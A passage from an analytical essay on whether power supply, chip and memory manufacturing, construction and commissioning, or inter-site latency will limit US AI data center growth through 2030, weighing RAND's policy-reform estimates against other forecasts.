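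Federal policy makes wind less useful as a substitute for gas turbines. GE Vernova's wind orders fell 40% in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because of weak demand for onshore turbines in North America, which the company blamed on permitting delays and uncertainty about tariffs. Its wind factories probably have room for more orders, unlike its gas factories. Reducing those delays and that uncertainty could therefore add equipment before any new factory is built, though the wind farms would still need land and a grid connection.

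The substitutes are strong evidence that the turbine backlog is not a fixed limit on AI, but weaker evidence that the whole industry can avoid a shortage. One developer can switch to engines in months. If dozens do, the engine makers will have long waits too. Bloom's planned output of 2 GW a year is only a tenth of GE Vernova's current turbine output. The industry is best protected when developers use several sources at once, because each source then has to supply less.

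### A chip factory ordered today adds little by 2030

China already has more spare electricity than advanced chips, and US developers could meet the same limit if power arrived much faster.

Making AI chips involves three main steps that are hard to scale up. A chip factory, or fab, makes the processor, and memory companies make the high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory closely enough for data to move between them at the speed needed. A shortage at any step limits the number of finished chips.

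This is an optimistic schedule for a new fab that a company orders in December 2026:

| Step | Assumed time | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Design, approve and construct the building | 2.5 years | mid-2029 |
| Install the machines and test production | 1 year | mid-2030 |
| Make the first chips, package them and build servers | 6 months | end of 2030 |

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later. At that pace, a fab announced now would reach volume production in mid-2031. New fabs also start slowly while engineers find the causes of defects. Chip supply before 2030 therefore depends mostly on fabs already under construction and on new machines in existing buildings.

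Packaging is quicker to expand because the machines are simpler. In 2024, TSMC roughly doubled its capacity for the type of packaging that AI chips use, and it planned to double it again in 2025.

Memory supply is harder to expand. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory in large volumes outside China. A given amount takes about three times as much factory capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity for phone and computer memory. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had already sold all its memory output for 2026.

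### What chip subsidies have changed

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered $39 billion to build and equip US chip factories, along with a tax credit. TSMC's award was up to $6.6 billion. The subsidies helped bring advanced chip production back to the United States, and TSMC's Arizona fab has made processors for Nvidia. Domestic production protects US developers a little if a war or earthquake stops production in Taiwan.

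The subsidies have done less to increase the total number of AI chips. Without the subsidies, companies would probably have built some of the fabs in Asia. The first Nvidia processors made in Arizona also had to go to Taiwan for packaging, and the packaging company Amkor doesn't expect to start production at its large Arizona plant until 2028.

Permit reform can speed up new chip factories, but too late to affect chip supply by 2030. Micron announced a large memory complex in New York in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026, after long state and federal environmental reviews. It doesn't expect the first chips until around 2030. A faster review might have brought them forward by a year or more. For a factory that hasn't started its review, the same saving would come in the 2030s.

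Even steady growth in chip supply may not support the past trend in training. EPRI found that the computation in the largest runs had grown 4.2-fold a year. If runs also last 15% longer each year, the chips in the largest run must compute 4.2 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 3.7 times as fast each year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold grows only 2.5-fold a year. The largest run would then need a growing share of the world's chips:

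(3.7 ÷ 2.5)⁴ ≈ 4.8.

If both trends continued from 2026 to 2030, that share would grow almost fivefold. A company could manage this for a while by using fewer chips to serve customers, but more electricity wouldn't solve the problem.

### Building and testing still take time

A construction crew can work on several buildings at once, but some steps in each building have to wait for others. Electricians can't connect switchgear in a room without a roof, and engineers can't test the cooling system until it has power. Large projects therefore open in stages. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW running in Abilene and six more US sites under construction, on the way to more than 9 GW by 2029.

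Before the servers start running, engineers test the building in a step called commissioning. They check each breaker, pump and generator, then run the whole system with heaters that use as much power as the servers will. They also cut the outside supply to see whether the backup works. If a test fails, they have to fix the fault and repeat the test.

Policy could even lengthen this step. The rules PJM proposed in November may require engineers to show that a new site can stay connected through a routine grid disturbance. The extra test is probably worthwhile, since a failure at one large campus can affect the grid across several states.

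Companies have more influence over this schedule than governments do. They can order electrical rooms that arrive assembled and tested, or reuse an existing building. xAI's 122-day project in Memphis used a former appliance factory, which spared it much of the usual construction, but few developers will find an empty factory big enough for a 1 GW campus.

### How distance limits a training run

Developers can train a model across several sites when no single site has enough power, but the speed of light sets a minimum delay on communication between sites. A signal in fiber-optic cable covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a message and its reply take at least 30 milliseconds between two sites 3,000 km apart.

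How much this delay slows training depends on how often chips at the two sites exchange results. Suppose one step of training takes 10 seconds. If the chips had to wait for each other 1,000 times during that step, the delay would add 30 seconds, and the run would take four times as long. If each site worked on its own data and exchanged results once per step, the delay would add only 0.03 seconds, or 0.3%. Developers can therefore spread a run over long distances if they keep the most frequent exchanges within each site.

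The amount of data is a separate problem. If the model has a trillion parameters and each site sends two bytes per parameter, each site sends 2 terabytes in one exchange. Sending that in 10 seconds requires 1.6 terabits a second in each direction. Developers can buy that capacity or compress the data. Where they need a new cable, faster permits can help it cross public land sooner.

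## How many gigawatts policy could add by 2030

Governments can change how much electricity is available by 2030, but they can't do much about the limits set by chips or the speed of light. In the most detailed estimate, RAND, a US research institute, found that four groups of reforms could together make 92 to 297 GW of US capacity available. Even the low figure is well above the 50 GW that EPRI expects US AI data centers to need in 2030. But RAND assumed that many reforms would work at once, and some of the capacity will probably arrive after 2030.

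### Where RAND's figures come from

*Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, December 2025) lists 66 barriers to supplying much more electricity. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) also starts from 66 barriers, but keeps only the 17 that could probably be removed by 2030 and that the federal government could meaningfully address. It sorts these into four groups.

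| Group | Examples of reforms | Estimated gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | federal land for energy sites, one environmental review for many similar projects | 16–54 GW |
| Connecting power plants | reuse of existing grid connections, clearer data on spare capacity | 65–130 GW |
| Existing transmission lines | dynamic line ratings, devices that steer power toward emptier lines | 0–7 GW or slightly more |
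| Supplemental generation | wider use of backup generators and on-site plants in emergencies | 11–106 GW |

The largest gain comes from grid connections, mainly because many existing ones are partly unused. A solar farm with a 100 MW connection doesn't use it at night, so a battery at the same site could send out power in the evening without waiting for a full grid study, an arrangement called surplus interconnection. A new plant can also take over the connection of one that is closing, as the Crane nuclear plant did with connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia.

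### What RAND expects without reform

Developers plan to add about 300 GW of rated capacity by 2030, roughly half on the grid and half behind the meter, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). RAND reduced this to 82 GW (33 GW on the grid and 49 GW behind the meter) after allowing for projects that developers never finish, old plants that close, and plants that can't run at full power when demand peaks.

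A utility has to replace a closing plant's output before it can serve new customers. If a region opens 8 GW of dependable capacity and closes 5 GW, new customers can use only 3 GW. CSIS therefore expected that delaying coal closures would make AI demand easier to meet but leave more closures to replace in the 2030s. In a separate commentary, RAND (2025) estimated that delaying half of the scheduled coal and gas closures would keep 22 GW available. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the Campbell plant makes it harder for the Energy Department to force such delays, but owners can still choose them.

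The 82 GW is also unevenly spread. Most of the planned grid additions are in Texas, and some other regions could end up with less dependable capacity than they have now.

### Why the ranges are so wide

The high total is 205 GW above the low one. Supplemental generation accounts for 95 GW of that difference because the amount it adds depends on how many data centers take part. A site may have enough generators to run without the grid, but its air permit may limit their hours, or its owner may see no reason to offer them.

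Estimates for new power plants depend heavily on how many projects developers finish. RAND calculated that raising every completion rate by one percentage point adds 5 GW of dependable capacity. A five-point rise would add 26 GW and bring the net increase to about 58 GW. Completion rates would have to rise by 13 to 26 points to account for all of the 65 to 130 GW that RAND estimates for connections, so much of that gain probably depends on reusing existing connections.

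The range for transmission lines starts at zero because better use of a line doesn't generate any electricity. It helps only if a power plant at one end has electricity to spare while customers at the other end need more.

### Why the four gains may not add up

RAND's totals are the plain sums of the four ranges:

16 + 65 + 0 + 11 = 92 GW

54 + 130 + 7 + 106 = 297 GW.

Adding the groups' gigawatts together gives the correct total only if each gigawatt appears in one group and doesn't depend on reforms in another. For example, if permits are holding up 10 GW of projects and grid connections are holding up 10 GW, but 6 GW of projects are in both groups, the total held up is 14 GW rather than 20 GW.

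| Reform | Projects freed |
|---|---|
| Faster permits only | 4 GW |
| Faster connections only | 4 GW |
| Both | 14 GW |

Measuring each reform alone and adding the results gives 8 GW, which is too low because it leaves out projects that need more than one reform. Crediting each reform with every project it touches raises the total to 20 GW, but this counts those projects more than once. RAND warns that faster permits will achieve little while connections remain backlogged, and recommends pursuing the reforms in parallel.

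The estimates in the 2025 commentary can easily overlap. The commentary attributes up to 64 GW to prioritizing dependable sources such as gas and batteries, up to 63 GW to finishing projects that are nearly ready to build, and up to 30 GW to adding batteries to wind and solar farms. A battery project that has signed contracts and sits beside a solar farm could count toward all three.

None of the four groups covers equipment supply either. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* warns that shortages of critical electrical equipment can delay power plants on the grid, plants at data centers and temporary off-grid power. If a reform allows 10 GW of gas projects to go ahead but their turbines arrive in 2031, it adds no capacity by 2030.

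### Other forecasts of the shortfall

Sercy and Reed (2025) made a similar forecast in *The arithmetic of availability* for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. They estimated that by 2030 the country would need 103 to 197 GW more at peak times and would add 118 GW, leaving anything from a surplus of 15 GW to a shortage of 79 GW.

The demand estimate combines 51 GW of growth from other customers with 33 to 109 GW from data centers, plus a safety margin of about 23%. The supply estimate applies past completion rates to projects waiting for a grid connection and counts only what each source can deliver at peak demand. Of the resulting 118 GW, gas and nuclear provide 37 GW, wind and solar 26 GW, and batteries and mixed plants 55 GW. That mix is a weakness for AI because data centers still need power after the batteries run down.

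Sercy and Reed's 118 GW is far above RAND's 33 GW for the grid, probably in part because RAND subtracts closures, which Sercy and Reed don't mention.

Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* found that planned power plants appear sufficient nationally, although data centers may take nearly half of the new capacity. Moody's estimated that data centers will need 45 GW of new generation through 2030, at a cost of $110 billion, according to The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026). Gas plants would supply more than 30 GW of it. Data centers already account for about 23 GW of GE Vernova's turbine contracts, so that much gas capacity is plausible, but only if most of those turbines arrive on time.

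Demand forecasts may be the least stable figures here. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US data center demand in 2035 from 106 to 194 GW, seven months after its previous estimate. The 88 GW increase is almost as large as RAND's low estimate for all its reforms combined.

### The case that electricity is the binding constraint

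CSIS based its case on developers' behavior in early 2025, when they cared more about getting power soon than about its price or even about access to the best chips.

CSIS cited data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that US developers could open more than 80 GW of data centers by 2030. It thought the biggest risk to that forecast was that the power sector might not be able to supply them. The country had almost no spare dependable capacity, and a gas plant ordered at the time was unlikely to run before 2030. Government data showed nearly 30 GW of new gas plants coming by that year, while a broader survey found that more than 70 GW was possible.

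Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that the country has enough electricity but can't get it to the right places, and that the debate over gas, solar and nuclear is a distraction from this harder problem. The argument fits RAND's finding that Texas will get most of the new grid capacity. A gigawatt there does little for Northern Virginia, because the main Texas grid has only weak links to its neighbors.

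### The case that developers can buy their way out

In December 2025, four researchers at Epoch AI took the opposite view in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, arguing that AI companies can afford to pay much more for power.

Ostrovsky likewise argued in July 2026 that decades of slow growth in US electricity supply are weak evidence that the country can't build faster, because demand barely grew either and prices after inflation stayed roughly flat. Developers can also turn to on-site power or flexible grid connections.

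The economics are strongly in Epoch's favor. Suppose a 1 GW campus costs its owner $10 billion a year, as assumed earlier, and buys power at $60 per megawatt-hour. Its annual electricity bill is

8.76 million MWh × $60 ≈ $526 million.

If the price of power tripled, the owner would pay about $1.05 billion more a year, or a tenth of the campus's annual cost. A finished campus that waited a year for cheap power would waste up to $10 billion, enough to cover that extra cost for more than nine years. New power plants are affordable too, at about $2.4 billion per gigawatt by Moody's figures, which is roughly what the campus costs in three months.

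But paying more may only move one buyer ahead of another, so Epoch's argument holds for the whole industry only to the extent that higher prices increase supply. Such an increase seems likely for solar panels and batteries, but much less likely before 2030 for large turbines, which are mostly sold out.

Horton (2026) made a similar objection in *AI is going to run out of power*, arguing that solar panels and batteries might supply a 100 MW site, but that a gigawatt campus also needs made-to-order high-voltage transformers, which have recently taken five years or more to arrive. Only some of the largest transformers typically take that long, so the objection is too strong as a general rule, but a developer still can't assume that a private solar network will be quick to build.

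### What happened in 2026

Many projects ran late. Horton cites a Bloomberg report that developers had planned 12 GW of campuses for 2026 but had only a third of that under construction. In November, the International Energy Agency found that power production and distribution were barely keeping up with AI data centers (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reported that grid constraints were holding up projects in the United States and Europe.

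The largest companies kept growing anyway. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Abilene campus grew from about 0.3 GW in April to more than 0.8 GW in November, and that New Carlisle passed 1 GW.

The delays show that money alone has not brought every project its power on time. Power was not necessarily the cause of every delay, since a campus without a foundation may lack financing, equipment or a town's approval. The completed projects show that a rich developer with a good site can still get a gigawatt. So CSIS is right about many sites today, especially in Northern Virginia, and Epoch is right that a wait for the grid doesn't have to stop the leading companies.

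The use of on-site gas partly supports both arguments. Developers turned to it because connecting to the grid took too long, as CSIS would expect, and they could afford it, as Epoch would expect. Neither argument covers the added emissions. If developers build and run every gas plant they have announced beside US data centers, emissions will rise by the equivalent of 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total, according to BloombergNEF.

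The dispute could intensify after 2030. If US AI data centers grew tenfold again, from 50 GW in 2030 to 500 GW in 2035, they would need more electricity than all US customers buy today. Horton argues that companies would have to start investing now in the factories and power lines needed for that growth.

### How much would be left for data centers

The following calculation combines these estimates for 2030. It counts growth from about 2025, so it leaves out the power that existing data centers already use:

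power left for new data centers = new dependable supply + policy gains − growth from other customers.

RAND's forecast without reform is 82 GW, and Sercy and Reed put growth from other customers at 51 GW:

82 + 0 − 51 = 31 GW.

EPRI expects US AI capacity to grow from 5 GW to 50 GW. Without reform, the power supply would fall at least 14 GW short, even if ordinary data centers didn't grow.

The full gains RAND estimates would raise the 31 GW to between 123 and 328 GW, but some reforms will come too late to deliver all of their gains by 2030. The shares in this table are rough judgments based on the rules and deadlines in earlier sections, not RAND's estimates.

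| Group | Why some of the gain comes late | Share counted | Gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | agencies have until June 2027 to write new procedures, and a full study could then last until mid-2029 | 25% | 4–13.5 GW |
| Connecting power plants | FERC's rule on automated studies is due in December 2027, and construction comes afterward | 50% | 32.5–65 GW |
| Existing transmission lines | sensors need little construction | 100% | 0–7 GW |
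| Supplemental generation | many generators already exist, but states may have to write rules for using them | 50% | 5.5–53 GW |
| Total | | | 42–138.5 GW |

These gains would leave 73 to 170 GW for new data centers. Even the low end would cover the growth EPRI expects.

### How much power the chips could use

BloombergNEF also forecast that US data centers will need about 118 GW in 2030, based on the number of chips it expects companies to buy (Walton 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). Subtracting the roughly 44 GW in use in 2024 leaves growth of about 74 GW. This is approximate, because the two figures may not measure capacity in the same way and the starting year is slightly earlier.

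| Case | Power left for new data centers | Power the new chips could use | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 31 GW | 74 GW | power |
| Low policy gains, discounted | 73 GW | 74 GW | power and chips about equally |
| High policy gains, discounted | 170 GW | 74 GW | chips |
| RAND's low total in full | 123 GW | 74 GW | chips |
| RAND's high total in full | 328 GW | 74 GW | chips |

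The first 43 GW of policy gains would therefore help AI far more than the next 100 GW would. If companies want only the 45 GW of growth that EPRI expects, neither power nor chips would run short in the last four cases.

Chip supply could turn out much larger. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would use about 30 GW at full power. If that total kept growing 1.8-fold a year, it would reach

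30 × 1.8⁵ ≈ 567 GW

worldwide in 2030. At the recent US share of 72%, about 408 GW of that would be in the United States. Growth since 2025 would be nearly 390 GW, so power would bind in every case in the table. Shortages of memory and new factories make five more years of such growth unlikely.

Even without further growth in chip output, power could stay scarce. The same trend adds 24 GW of chips worldwide in 2026. If companies sold that much every year through 2030, the US share would need

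24 × 5 × 0.72 ≈ 86 GW.

Power would then be the tighter limit in the low policy case, with 73 GW available, but chips would still be the limit in the high policy case.

### Which assumptions matter most

The calculation includes no safety margin. With the 23% margin that Sercy and Reed used, the power left for new data centers would fall to 16 GW without reform, 50 GW with low policy gains and 128 GW with high ones. Low gains would still cover EPRI's forecast, but power would clearly run out before chips.

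Starting from Sercy and Reed's supply forecast of 118 GW instead of RAND's 82 GW would leave 67 GW for data centers without any reform. The 36 GW difference between the forecasts is almost as large as the 42 GW that policy adds in the low case.

There is also little evidence yet on how well connection reforms work. BloombergNEF found that the Texas plan to study large loads in groups had not yet shown any benefit, although the first group started only recently. The largest gain RAND identifies comes from connecting power plants rather than data centers, but it also depends on whether faster studies lead to finished plants.

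RAND's forecast assumes that data centers need firm power at all hours. If many of them accepted brief cuts in grid power, they could use some of the spare capacity that Duke researchers found on the existing grid. Adding that capacity to RAND's supplemental generation could count some of the same power twice, because data centers can cut their grid demand by switching to backup generators.

Location could change the result most. Suppose Texas has 20 GW more than its data centers can use and PJM is 20 GW short. The national total would balance, but PJM couldn't power its new sites. Developers could use part of the Texas surplus by moving work there, but a company that has already built in Virginia would still have to wait for power.
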